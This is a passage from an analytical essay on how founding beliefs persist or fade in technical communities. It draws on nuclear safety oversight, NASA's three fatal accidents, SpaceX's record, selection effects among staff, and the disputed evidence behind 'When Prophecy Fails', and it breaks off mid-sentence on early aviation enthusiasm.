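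Japan then created a stricter and more independent regulator. Suzuki fears that this regulator has produced a new safety myth. He says the regulator sets "homework", the companies complete it, and everyone takes a passing grade as proof of safety, so nobody prepares for dangers the regulator failed to imagine. Kemeny's commission had the same worry about American rules in 1979. Suzuki wants more dialogue between the regulator and the companies, but private dialogue contributed to the old system's failure. Shunichi Tanaka, the new regulator's first chairman, therefore insisted on holding discussions in public.

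### Naval Reactors and the duty to disagree

The US Navy has used nuclear reactors since the 1950s. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded its propulsion program, Naval Reactors, in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. He demanded extreme dedication from his staff, even though he had little faith that the technology was a gift to humanity. In his farewell testimony to Congress in 1982, he called nuclear-powered ships a "necessary evil" and said he would sink them all.

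In Rickover's program, a single director is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal, and for training the people who run them. Bowman (2003), in *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*, explained how this arrangement outlived Rickover. When Rickover retired, President Reagan signed an order, which Congress later put into law, that gives the director the rank of four-star admiral, authority in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and an eight-year term. A director who serves that long is likely to still be in the job when any shortcuts he took cause problems.

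Bowman was praising an organization he led, so his testimony needs outside support, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) provides. The board investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle *Columbia* and found that NASA's safety staff lacked independence from the managers they had to check. It used the Navy's programs as a benchmark. In Naval Reactors, the engineers who set technical requirements do not answer to managers responsible for cost and schedule. Only those engineers can waive a requirement, so a program manager who is running late cannot decide that a test is unnecessary.

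The program also expects people to disagree. Contractors make their recommendations in formal, peer-reviewed written reports, which must include minority opinions. If nobody dissents, leaders tell managers to make a thorough critical examination themselves, so unanimity gives managers more work instead of less.

Naval Reactors relies heavily on accidents at other organizations to train its people. Between 1996 and 2003, it taught more than 5,000 of them about the loss of the Shuttle *Challenger*. The board found that NASA had not used its own accidents to train new engineers in this way. Naval Reactors also records the reason for every technical requirement, so an engineer who later wants to drop one can find out what it was meant to prevent.

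A separate program, SUBSAFE, protects submarines from flooding. The Navy started it two months after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, and limited how deep each submarine could dive until independent inspectors recertified it. The staff who check compliance are separate from the program's managers, and the board judged the program "relatively immune" to budget pressure. Crews and engineers still study the loss of *Thresher* and of a second submarine, *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968.

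By 2003 the Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Luck is a poor explanation. After Three Mile Island, Chauncey Starr of the utilities' research institute estimated that such an accident had a 50-50 chance of occurring every 400 reactor-years. At that rate the Navy would have had nine or ten such accidents. The comparison is rough, since Starr had little evidence and naval reactors are much smaller than commercial ones. But the pressurized-water reactor at Three Mile Island was a type that engineers first designed for submarines, so differences in basic technology cannot explain much of the gap.

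### Plants that inspect one another

American utilities borrowed some of the Navy's approach after Three Mile Island. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the Navy's first nuclear submarine. INPO sends each plant a team roughly every two years that includes staff from other companies' plants. The team watches people work, grades the plant and discusses the result with the utility's chief executive. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

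The utilities had a selfish reason to accept this, even without faith in a mission. Weinberg had observed that television turns an accident anywhere into an accident everywhere, and the political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. A well-run plant could close because of a badly run one 1,000 miles away, so its managers had reason to care about other plants' standards.

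Peer pressure worked better when a regulator backed it. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing letter to the directors of the company that ran the plant, and the company's top executives left.

Industry and federal oversight can fail at the same time. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's teams nor the federal inspectors had noticed. The regulator had let the company avoid an early shutdown by delaying the inspection that led to the discovery.

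### Conviction or authority

The failures and the successes both involved people with strong convictions. Many people in the civilian industry were convinced that their plants were safe, while Rickover's staff worked on the assumption that a reactor would hurt someone if they relaxed. If this difference in belief explains the difference in safety, the content of a conviction matters more than its strength.

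A simpler explanation is that Naval Reactors had legal authority, a protected budget, one owner and no electricity to sell, and perhaps anyone would be careful under those conditions. The Columbia board's third benchmark supports this. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force, has no stake in the schedule or the cost. Launches it verified failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The rockets may have differed in other ways, but the board's explanation did not depend on what the inspectors believed about rockets.

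Authority and money cannot be the whole explanation, though, because some organizations had both and still did badly. American nuclear regulators in the 1970s had legal powers that they hardly used. The Soviet navy had military discipline, state funding and a mission of national defense, yet reactor accidents killed crew members or shipyard workers on its submarines K-19 in 1961, K-27 in 1968 and K-431 in 1985. Naval Reactors, by contrast, had authority reserved for safety and held by people who expected to need it.

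The Babcock & Wilcox engineer understood the danger at Three Mile Island more than a year before the accident but lacked the authority to get a memo turned into an instruction. In these cases, believing in danger seems to make people look for trouble, but they need authority to act on what they find. This interpretation is based on a handful of organizations, most of which investigators studied because something had gone wrong. Beliefs that seem complacent after an accident might have seemed reasonable before it.

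Weinberg's example is a reason not to divide people too neatly into those who think a technology is safe and those who think it is dangerous. He had worried about those 15 billion curies for decades and had asked society to guard them more or less forever. Yet he was comfortable in March 1979, because the numbers looked good and there had not yet been a meltdown.

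## Space flight: visionary founders and three fatal accidents

Space flight grew at least partly out of a dream, unlike nuclear power, which grew out of a wartime weapon. People planned to settle other planets decades before anyone could put an object into orbit. This makes space flight a good case for studying what happens to a founding belief once the technology works. It also provides evidence about safety, because official investigators studied all three accidents that killed crews aboard NASA spacecraft.

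### A movement to leave the Earth

Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, taught that humanity's "common task" was to resurrect everyone who had ever died. *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism* (Siddiqi, 2016) explains that Fedorov expected people to gather the particles of the dead from across the universe and then settle the resurrected on other worlds, because the Earth could not hold them all.

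In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a provincial schoolteacher, published the first mathematical account of how a liquid-fueled rocket could reach space. From 1914 he also published booklets of philosophy. His views were an ideology by almost any definition, and parts of it were vile. He believed that atoms are alive and indestructible, that death is therefore an illusion, and that people in space would evolve into an immortal species living on sunlight. He also wanted the peoples he called the "lowest races" to die out.

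Siddiqi thinks most of the popular accounts that trace the Soviet space program to these two men and to a school of thought called Russian cosmism are wrong. Writers began using the term "Russian cosmism" only around 1970. Tsiolkovsky's handwritten notes suggest that he saw Fedorov in a library but never spoke to him, and Siddiqi found no evidence that Fedorov inspired any of the active space campaigners of the 1920s. Tsiolkovsky credited the novelist Jules Verne with the idea of exploring space with rockets. Many engineers came to space flight through adventure stories and popular science, but few seem to have come through cosmism, the most extravagant doctrine.

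In Moscow in 1924, so many people came to a lecture on interplanetary travel that the museum hosting it had to call the police. Nearly 180 listeners paid to join a new space society, according to *Space Enthusiasms* (Siddiqi, 2015). Such societies got little help from the government. One leading member, Fridrikh Tsander, had quit his job at an engine factory to design a space plane and lived on gifts from friends. Sergei Korolev, who later led the design of Sputnik, the first satellite, read the popular science of this period and wrote to one of its authors.

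In Germany, Wernher von Braun joined an amateur rocket society at 18 and was soon building missiles for the army. Concentration-camp prisoners assembled his V-2, and more people died making the missile than in attacks with it. After the war he worked for the US Army and then NASA, where he led development of the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Historians disagree about how far he served the Nazis for the sake of space travel and how far he used it as an excuse afterward, but in either case his career shows that a person with a distant goal can come to accept great harm.

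The American sociologist William Sims Bainbridge argued in 1976 that a social movement had started space flight, and he restated the case in *The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited* (2002). First, thinkers such as Tsiolkovsky worked out the idea separately. Their readers then found one another and formed societies in Germany, America, Russia and Britain. Von Braun and Korolev took the movement on what Bainbridge calls a "military detour" to get money, and finally governments absorbed it into their space programs. Bainbridge thinks movements lose their early enthusiasm to bureaucracy at this last stage, a process similar to what Weber called routinization. Bainbridge regrets this because he doubts that ordinary commercial, military or scientific motives will ever take people to live on other planets. He hopes for a new movement, and so writes partly as an advocate.

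### Salvation by rocket

Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, went further in a 2013 paper that described human space flight as a religion. In The Planetary Society's *Is Human Spaceflight a Religion?* (2024), he explains that he started from the criteria American tax officials use to decide whether a group is religious, and found that space flight met them fairly well. It has revered figures, the astronauts, and a villain, President Richard Nixon, who cut the program back after the Moon landings. Its rituals include suiting up before a launch. Above all, it offers salvation for the species rather than for individual souls. Its adherents believe that the Earth will one day become uninhabitable and that only people who have left it will survive.

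A list of resemblances proves little, since football clubs also have heroes, villains and rituals. The promise of salvation is stronger evidence, because it tells humanity what it must do and many people in the field are morally committed to it. Anthropology News reports that a sense of destiny motivates many space workers, including some who are not religious. Engdahl, in *Space colonization, faith, and Pascal's Wager*, accepts Launius's point that the belief in survival through space flight rests on faith, but replies that the belief that human extinction would be a tragedy does too. She is right about extinction, which is a question of values, but whether a settlement on Mars could survive without supplies from Earth is a forecast, and evidence could count against it.

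Launius also retells a story he heard from NASA veterans, which he admits he cannot verify. In the story, a social scientist in the 1960s asked people in various organizations what their jobs were. Those at other organizations said they were bookkeepers or secretaries, but everyone at NASA said they were helping to get to the Moon.

### What the Cold War paid for

Governments paid for rockets mostly to beat one another. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Human Spaceflight*, President Kennedy said that the only justification for Apollo, the program to land people on the Moon, was the hope of beating the Soviets. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) reports that NASA's share of federal spending peaked at almost 4 percent during Apollo and was about 1 percent or less from the early 1970s, and that NASA's inflation-adjusted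 budget fell by 59 percent between 1965 and 1975.

The wider public never shared the movement's enthusiasm. In surveys that Bainbridge cites, 7.8 percent of Americans wanted to spend more on space in 1973, and 10.8 percent did in 1998. The armed forces had their own reasons for going to space. According to *Motivations for Spaceflight* (2006), the Department of Defense spent $19 billion on space in 2003, compared with NASA's $14 billion. Launius himself lists human destiny as only one of five reasons for space flight in that volume.

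Cold War rivalry explains the size and timing of the budgets very well, but it is a weaker explanation for why both superpowers had people with rocket designs and years of practice when the money arrived. In *The Red Rockets' Glare*, Siddiqi argues that Sputnik came from both the state's drive to harness science and a popular enthusiasm that often owed little to the state. That seems right, and Bainbridge concedes that historians can debate how long the movement stayed influential.

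The fall in spending is a better test of whether belief lasts, because belief that depended on the budget should have shrunk with it. Michael Michaud, who studied American pro-space groups, found that they grew rapidly between 1977 and 1981, after the program's fortunes had declined. A substantial group therefore kept the belief long after governments had stopped paying for it, though its members had chosen to join, so their views don't show what the average rocket engineer thought.

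### Apollo 1 and "go fever"

On January 27, 1967, the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died when fire swept through their Apollo capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Pure oxygen filled the cabin at slightly more than atmospheric pressure, and nylon and other common materials burn fiercely in those conditions. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove, and because it opened inward, the rising pressure held it shut. Investigators suspected an electrical fault but never identified the exact source.

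Many people blame the fire on "go fever", an eagerness to keep moving toward launch that makes problems look smaller than they are. Kennedy had promised a Moon landing before 1970. An internal review in 1965 had criticized the capsule's manufacturer for delays and poor workmanship. The crew, worried about flammable material in the cabin, gave the program's manager a photograph of themselves praying over a model of the capsule. He ordered his staff to deal with the problem, but much of the material was still there on the day of the fire. The flight director Gene Kranz recalled in his memoir that he told his team they had been too "gung ho" about the schedule, and that none of them had stood up and stopped the work.

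The official investigators did not reach that conclusion. In an essay in *NASA Cultures* (2006), the historian Alexander Brown compares the reports on NASA's three accidents and finds that the Apollo report treated poor engineering practice as the only cause. The report is weak evidence against go fever, because investigators who look only for engineering faults will not find haste. Brown himself thinks the engineers who designed and managed the capsule had lost touch with the technicians who built it.

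Haste may explain the shoddy wiring, but not the pure oxygen, which NASA had used on all 16 of its earlier crewed flights without a fire. NASA had not classified the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel. Frank Borman, an astronaut on the review board, told Congress that nobody had fully appreciated the danger. As at Three Mile Island, people had taken a clean record as evidence that they understood a risk they had hardly studied.

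NASA then spent more than 20 months making the capsule safer before it flew another crew. Engineers designed a hatch that opened outward in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material and mixed nitrogen into the cabin air on the launch pad. The agency kept its mission and its deadline, and landed on the Moon in July 1969. The mission may have contributed to the fire, but it did not prevent NASA from learning from the accident.

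### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

NASA built the Space Shuttle to make space flight routine, and declared it "operational" in 1982 after four test flights. On January 28, 1986, *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into the 25th Shuttle flight, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber O-ring meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer (2006) recount in *Analysis of NASA’s Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident* that NASA had postponed the launch several times, and that forecasters expected an overnight temperature in the twenties Fahrenheit, very cold for Florida.

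Vaughan spent years studying why NASA launched Challenger. She attributed the decision to the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a known departure from safe performance as normal. The design did not allow for any damage to the O-rings, but engineers found some after the second flight. They examined it and calculated that the joint could tolerate more. NASA flew again, and that decision became the precedent for the next one.

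Later warnings were hard to interpret. A flight with damage might be followed by one without any, so engineers thought they had solved the problem. When something new went wrong, the circumstances were so unusual that a repeat seemed unlikely. Eventually damage became so common that people took it as a sign that the joint was working as predicted, and each successful landing seemed to confirm this.

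Production pressure, the need to meet schedules and budgets, made the pattern harder to break. The White House and Congress had given NASA too little money for its ambitions, and NASA had to keep to its schedule to secure the next year's funds. It did halt flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, so its managers were not simply reckless. But it would not halt them to study an ambiguous problem thoroughly when the Shuttle seemed to be surviving it. Senior officials could not easily correct the mistake either, because they relied on the same engineers and managers for their information. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, which can happen without anyone hiding anything.

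On the evening before the Challenger launch, 34 people in three places discussed the cold by telephone for several hours. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting. Managers wanted figures that the engineers did not have, and Thiokol then reversed its recommendation. In Vaughan's account, the participants followed the usual procedure for a launch review, and this convinced them that they had done everything possible for safety.

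If Vaughan is right, these managers resembled the professionals whom forecasters expected to replace the visionaries. They respected procedure, demanded data and worried about the schedule. She says NASA had replaced Apollo's purely technical culture with a "culture of production" that valued businesslike efficiency and obedience to the hierarchy.

The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers, blamed the managers more directly. It found that Thiokol had changed its position to accommodate a major customer, and that NASA had required the contractor to prove a launch unsafe when it should have required proof of safety. Vaughan agrees that this reversed normal practice, so the managers kept to the format of the review but abandoned its most important rule. The commission also thought that past success and NASA's "well-nurtured image of the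 program" might have made managers forget that the Shuttle was still experimental. Pride played some part in the decision, even if nobody on the call was a zealot.

### Columbia and the "perfect place"

On February 1, 2003, *Columbia* broke up on its way home from the 113th Shuttle flight, killing another seven people. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and punctured the left wing. When the Shuttle reentered the atmosphere, hot air flowed through the hole and melted the wing's aluminum structure.

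Foam had damaged the Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles since the first flight. NASA had expected to replace tiles regularly, so it treated the damage as a maintenance problem from the start. Vaughan notes that worried engineers had written a series of memos about the O-rings, but nobody left similar memos about foam. A few days after the accident, the Shuttle program's manager held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it", almost the same words Weinberg had used about reactors.

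Some engineers worried during the flight and tried to get satellite pictures of the wing. Managers blocked the attempts because the engineers had not used the proper channels, even though the managers themselves were relying on the informal opinion of one influential colleague.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced part of the trouble to Apollo. The Moon landings had left NASA's staff with an image of the agency as a "perfect place", the best organization humans could create for such work. They kept this image long after NASA had lost its money and its central role in the Cold War. Trying to protect this image, managers lost the ability to accept criticism and rejected the recommendations of many outside panels. In 1990 one of these panels warned that NASA would probably lose another Shuttle within several years.

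NASA's response to the Rogers Commission is a more concrete example. The commission asked for a central safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office but left the safety staff at each space center under that center's director, and the programs they checked still paid for their work. Naval Reactors had the opposite arrangement. Pride is one explanation for NASA's choice, but the directors may also just have wanted to keep control of their own staff, as directors in any large organization might.

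The board blamed budget cuts, staff cuts and schedule pressure as well as pride. Over the previous decade the Shuttle program's budget had lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power, compared with 13 percent for NASA as a whole. The program's workforce fell 42 percent, from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. NASA had also committed the Shuttle to building the International Space Station, so every launch delay now delayed the station too.

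Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA for most of that period, was both a visionary and a cost-cutter. He wanted to send people to Mars, and he hoped to move NASA's engineers off the Shuttle and onto that work. This gave him a reason to economize on the Shuttle, even though it was the vehicle carrying people at the time. He cut costs under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper", and in 1994 he told an audience that warnings about the effect of budget cuts on Shuttle safety were "a bunch of crap".

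### What two estimates of the risk implied

After the *Challenger* accident, Richard Feynman, the physicist who praised the Shuttle's software group, asked people in the program how likely a flight was to lose the vehicle and its crew. He wrote in an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report that the estimates ranged from roughly 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

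NASA eventually flew 135 missions. If *p* is the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight, the expected number of losses is $135p$, and the chance of at least two losses is

$$1-(1-p)^{135}-135p(1-p)^{134}$$

The table also includes the risk implied by 98 percent reliability, the middle of the range that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment gave in 1989.

| Source of the estimate | Risk per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of at least two losses |
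|---|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | about 1 in 1.1 million |
| Working engineers | about 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |
| Office of Technology Assessment | about 1 in 50 | 2.7 | 75% |

Two losses in 135 flights would be unsurprising if the engineers' estimate were right, but almost impossible if the managers' were. Two losses are too few to determine the risk precisely, and are consistent with anything from about 1 in 19 to 1 in 560. NASA later estimated that the risk fell from roughly 1 in 10 on the early flights to about 1 in 90 by the end, so even the engineers were probably too optimistic at first.

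Feynman collected the answers after an accident, which may have made the engineers more pessimistic. But before the accident, a safety officer had arrived at a similar figure from the history of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25 of which had failed. NASA officials objected that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", but this was a requirement rather than a measurement of the Shuttle's reliability.

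Devotion to space flight can't explain the thousandfold gap between managers' and engineers' estimates, because both groups served the same mission. Feynman suggested two explanations. Managers may have exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability to keep government funding, or they may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with the engineers. The first would be ordinary salesmanship. The second would fit both Vaughan's structural secrecy and the board's "perfect place".

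### Old ambitions on an ordinary budget

The pride NASA inherited from Apollo led it to resist outsiders who could have warned it. The routine that replaced Apollo also did harm, because staff came to treat an experimental vehicle as a delivery service and a known defect as a maintenance item. Removing only one of these problems might not have been enough. A humbler NASA would still have had a schedule to keep and foam falling off its fuel tanks. If pride had remained, NASA might have ignored outside panels even without a schedule to keep.

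The two also made each other worse. When the Cold War ended, NASA lost its strongest claim on public money, and the board criticized it for failing to adjust its ambitions. NASA still had Apollo's ambitions but only an ordinary budget, and it made up the difference partly by cutting safety staff. Without a mission, it might have canceled the space station or flown the Shuttle less often, and with Apollo's share of the budget, it might have been able to afford both programs and a strong safety staff.

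NASA acquired the routines of a mature organization but kept its belief in itself, which is evidence against the forecast that technical communities become sober as they mature. But the Apollo program was at least as devoted to its mission and corrected its mistakes more thoroughly, which is a reason to doubt blaming that belief for the accidents. However, Apollo had more money to correct mistakes, and it ended after 11 crewed flights, too few to reveal a risk of 1 in 100.

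Vaughan and the Columbia board agree on most of this, but their accounts are not independent, because Vaughan worked on the board's staff and largely wrote the chapter of its report that compares the two Shuttle accidents. She also warns against hindsight, because NASA accepted anomalies on every Shuttle mission and most of them never hurt anyone.

### SpaceX and the return of the founders

Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 to make it possible for people to live on Mars. *What Is Space For?*, in The New Atlantis, quotes him as saying in 2013 that humanity must spread to other planets or "risk going extinct". In February 2026 he wrote that the company had turned its attention to a city on the Moon, which it could build sooner, but that its larger mission had not changed. The old belief therefore persists at the company that launches the most rockets, almost seventy years after Sputnik.

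The belief may also save SpaceX money. Casey Dreier, who interviewed Launius for The Planetary Society, suggested that the company is cheaper than its rivals because an almost religious zeal leads its employees to work 80 hours a week for the same pay. Launius agreed, and compared the employees to people who enter the ministry. Neither offered figures, and SpaceX also saves a lot by reusing its rockets.

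Zeal has not made SpaceX's main rocket, the Falcon 9, unreliable. By the end of 2025 the company had launched it more than 500 times. Two of those flights failed outright, in 2015 and 2024, and another rocket exploded on the launch pad in 2016 while the company was preparing a test. Fewer than 1 flight in 250 failed, compared with 1 in 68 for the Shuttle. Most of the flights carried satellites, however. About 20 carried crews, and nobody died, but even if the risk of a fatal accident were 1 in 100 per flight, there would be an 82 percent chance of no deaths in 20 flights.

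Starship, the much larger rocket that SpaceX is developing for the Moon and Mars, has failed far more often. In 2025 the company lost the upper stage on three of five test flights, and another exploded on a test stand. Nobody was aboard. SpaceX flies early versions to find out what breaks, which is a reasonable way to develop a rocket as long as the debris lands away from people.

The company's safety record with its own workers is much worse. In November 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries since 2014, including crushed limbs, amputations and one death. At Starbase, the Texas site where SpaceX builds Starship, the 2022 rate was 4.8 injuries per 100 workers, six times the industry average of 0.8. TechCrunch reported a rate of 4.27 for 2024, still far above that of comparable manufacturers. Some of the gap may exist because Starbase is a construction site as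 well as a factory.

Tom Moline, a former SpaceX engineer, told Reuters that the company used the goal of reaching Mars to justify setting aside anything in its way, including worker safety. SpaceX had fired him after he and others complained about the workplace, so he is not a neutral witness. People with the same goal also build and fly the Falcon 9, so the goal may not fully explain the company's treatment of worker safety. The different consequences of rocket failures and worker injuries may explain more. When a Falcon 9 fails, SpaceX can lose a customer's satellite, and federal regulators can ground the rocket until they accept the company's explanation. By contrast, Reuters found that safety regulators had fined SpaceX only about $50,000 for worker injuries in almost a decade.

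## Why belief lasts in some technical communities and fades in others

Programming, nuclear power and space flight all kept some of their believers as the technology matured. Several explanations are possible, and each predicts differently when belief should fade. Aviation and electricity are good tests of these explanations because they lost most of their believers.

### Who joins and who stays

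The simplest explanation is that people who believe in a technology's larger purpose are more likely to look for work in it, and they put up with more before they leave. This can sustain belief in a community without anyone being persuaded.

An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose 30 percent of the candidates for jobs at a lab are believers, and believers are three times as likely as the others to join. Believers then make up 0.9/1.6, or 56 percent, of recruits. Suppose also that 10 percent of believers leave each year, compared with 20 percent of the others, so that believers stay for ten years on average and the others for five. If the lab hires the same number of people every year, the long-run share of believers among its staff is

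$$\frac{0.5625/0.10}{0.5625/0.10+0.4375/0.20}=0.72$$

So a lab can hire from a mostly unbelieving pool and end up with a staff of almost three-quarters believers, without anyone changing their mind. A new lab would still be at only about 65 percent after ten years. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as these further invented cases show.

| Assumptions | Believers among recruits | Believers among staff in the long run |
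|---|---|---|
| As above | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone leaves at the same rate | 56% | 56% |
| The lab doubles in size every year | 56% | 58% |
| Only 10% of candidates are believers | 25% | 40% |
| Only 10% are believers, and they are 1.5 times as likely to join | 14% | 25% |

Fast growth weakens the effect of loyalty, because most of the staff are always new. The bottom row shows what might happen when a field becomes famous and well paid and starts to attract people who would once have gone into banking. Selection can therefore dilute belief as well as preserve it. If it dilutes belief, veterans should believe more than new hires, and belief should fall as pay rises relative to other jobs.

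The assumption about who leaves may be wrong for some organizations, because a believer who loses faith in an employer has a reason to quit that someone who came for the salary does not. Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos is an example. To measure this, a lab would have to ask people about their convictions when they join and again when they leave.

### Promises, rivals and high stakes

Sociologists who study expectations have a different explanation. The promoters of a new technology need funds and staff before they have a product, so they describe what it will do. Investors and researchers who believe the description act on it, and their commitment makes it more credible to the next group.

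Vague promises should last longest. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promoters of a broad promise can change the product or the name after a disappointment, whereas a failure is harder to recover from when the product is as narrowly defined as insulin. The paper uses AGI as its example of "deep hype", a promise to transform civilization at some undefined date. It relies on statements by industry leaders, so it is better evidence of how a promise keeps attracting money than of whether engineers believe it. A promise may also keep attracting money because it is gradually coming true.

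The idea that money sustains belief fits AI research better than space flight. After AI funding collapsed in the late 1980s, many researchers stopped talking about human-level machines, and some avoided the term "artificial intelligence" altogether. Pro-space groups, however, grew after NASA's budget had fallen.

Competition for staff may also help belief last. A company with a cause can hire believers for less, or get longer hours from them for the same pay, and its rivals must then pay more or find a cause of their own. If so, companies should talk about their missions most where specialists are scarce, and some of that talk should be insincere. Competition for customers discourages such talk. Airline passengers, for example, compare fares and timetables and have little interest in the airline's vision of the future.

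People also find it hard to discuss a technology that might kill or save millions without using moral and historical language, which they take from the surrounding culture. The historian Joseph Corn, quoted in Patheos' *The Winged Gospel*, thought that Christianity had left Americans, including nonbelievers, with "a cargo of assumptions and rhetorical patterns" that they applied to the airplane. But high stakes alone cannot sustain a belief. Airliners carry hundreds of people and bombers can destroy cities, yet few people now treat aviation as a cause.

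### When Prophecy Fails

One proposal is that contrary evidence can strengthen a belief. *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, did much to popularize this idea. They had posed as believers to join a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said she received messages from extraterrestrials. Martin predicted that a great flood would come on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand.

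According to the book, no saucer came, and early that morning Martin received a message that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. Followers who had been avoiding reporters now sought them out. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief alongside a fact that contradicts it. A person who has given up a job or a reputation for a belief may find it easier to recruit new believers than to admit a mistake.

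*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's recently unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims were false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the prophecy failed. According to the book, nobody published the first announcement by Charles Laughead, a physician and Martin's most important follower, but a UFO magazine printed it in September 1954. The researchers recorded in their notes that members pressed five visiting boys to accept that they were among the 144,000 people to be saved. The group broke up soon after the prophecy failed. Martin told another magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and she never defended the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

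The researchers also helped produce the behavior they reported. Martin's followers called Riecken "Brother Henry" and treated him as a spiritual authority. When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed and told him, "I've cut every bridge," adding that he could not let himself doubt. Riecken went back inside and announced that his own doubts were gone. Martin brightened at this and wrote the message about the light. Another observer faked messages from space. Researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the group, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*.

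Kelly is convincing about the recruiting and the interference, because the evidence comes from the researchers themselves. His claim that no follower kept a lasting belief in the prophecy is less certain, since most of them are still anonymous and he infers a good deal from their silence. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads deepened their commitment to UFOs. They went on to study alien messages in Latin America, and Martin taught new followers under the name Sister Thedra. Kelly does not count this as lasting belief in the prophecy, because events had refuted only the flood and the rescue. For technical communities, though, it may be the most useful part of the story, because the leaders stayed committed to the cause after dropping the date.

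Most other groups seem to have done worse than the book implied. The religious scholar J. Gordon Melton argued in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985) that failed prophecies rarely destroy a group. But by Kelly's count, two of the five groups Melton cited as survivors had broken up immediately. Kelly argues in a second article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), that scholars have mostly studied groups that lasted long enough to be noticed, and that even in their case studies the most common outcome was that the group ended. Groups did better if their prophecy came from a widely accepted source such as the Bible than from a leader's private revelation.

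The evidence for cognitive dissonance extends beyond one UFO group to thousands of later experiments, according to *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones, 2026). In one, Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God came to believe more strongly in his divinity. The paper also notes that Festinger expected belief to intensify only under five conditions. The believer must be deeply convinced, must have made sacrifices that are hard to undo, and must have the support of fellow believers. The belief must be specific enough for events to refute, and the refutation must be undeniable. Promises about technology often don't meet the last two conditions, because events can't clearly refute a promise that has no date.

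Researchers also dispute the experimental evidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a 2024 project in which 39 laboratories tested nearly 4,900 people. Students who wrote an essay in favor of higher tuition fees became more favorable to them, as the theory predicts. But being free to refuse made no difference, although the theory says it should. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones object that even the students who were given no choice felt fairly free. Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that the older studies were often too small to be reliable.

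A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that if Kelly's *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* is right, Festinger and his colleagues fit their own theory better than Martin did, because their prediction failed and they campaigned for it anyway.

Selection could produce much of what cognitive dissonance is supposed to explain. When a forecast fails, the half-convinced leave first, so the average commitment of those who remain rises even if no one becomes more convinced. An outsider who visited before and after would see a smaller, more devoted group and might conclude that the failure had strengthened its members' faith.

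### Routinization, and two causes that faded

Max Weber thought that movements built on an inspiring leader are unstable. The leader eventually dies or leaves, and the followers want secure incomes. So the movement creates salaries, ranks and rules for choosing a successor, and people come to obey the office instead of the person. Newcomers then join for a career. Weber called this routinization. If this explains fading belief, conviction should weaken as an organization ages and grows, especially after the founders are gone, whether or not their promises come true.

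An organization can also use its offices to maintain belief by training people who never met the founder. The Catholic Church has had a bureaucracy and written law for most of its history and still has over a billion members. Routinization therefore explains how authority changes better than it predicts whether belief will disappear.

Aviation is the best-documented case of a technology that inspired near-religious faith and then lost it. Corn's *The Winged Gospel*, from the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, describes Americans in the 1920s who called themselves "disciples" and "missionaries" and expected airplanes to end war, bring equality and give every family its own plane. In 1915 the editor of *Flying* called the European war "the last great war in history" because he expected airplanes to soon remove the rivalries that caused wars. According to American Heritage, the promoter Alfred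 Lawson said that God had called him to spread the word.

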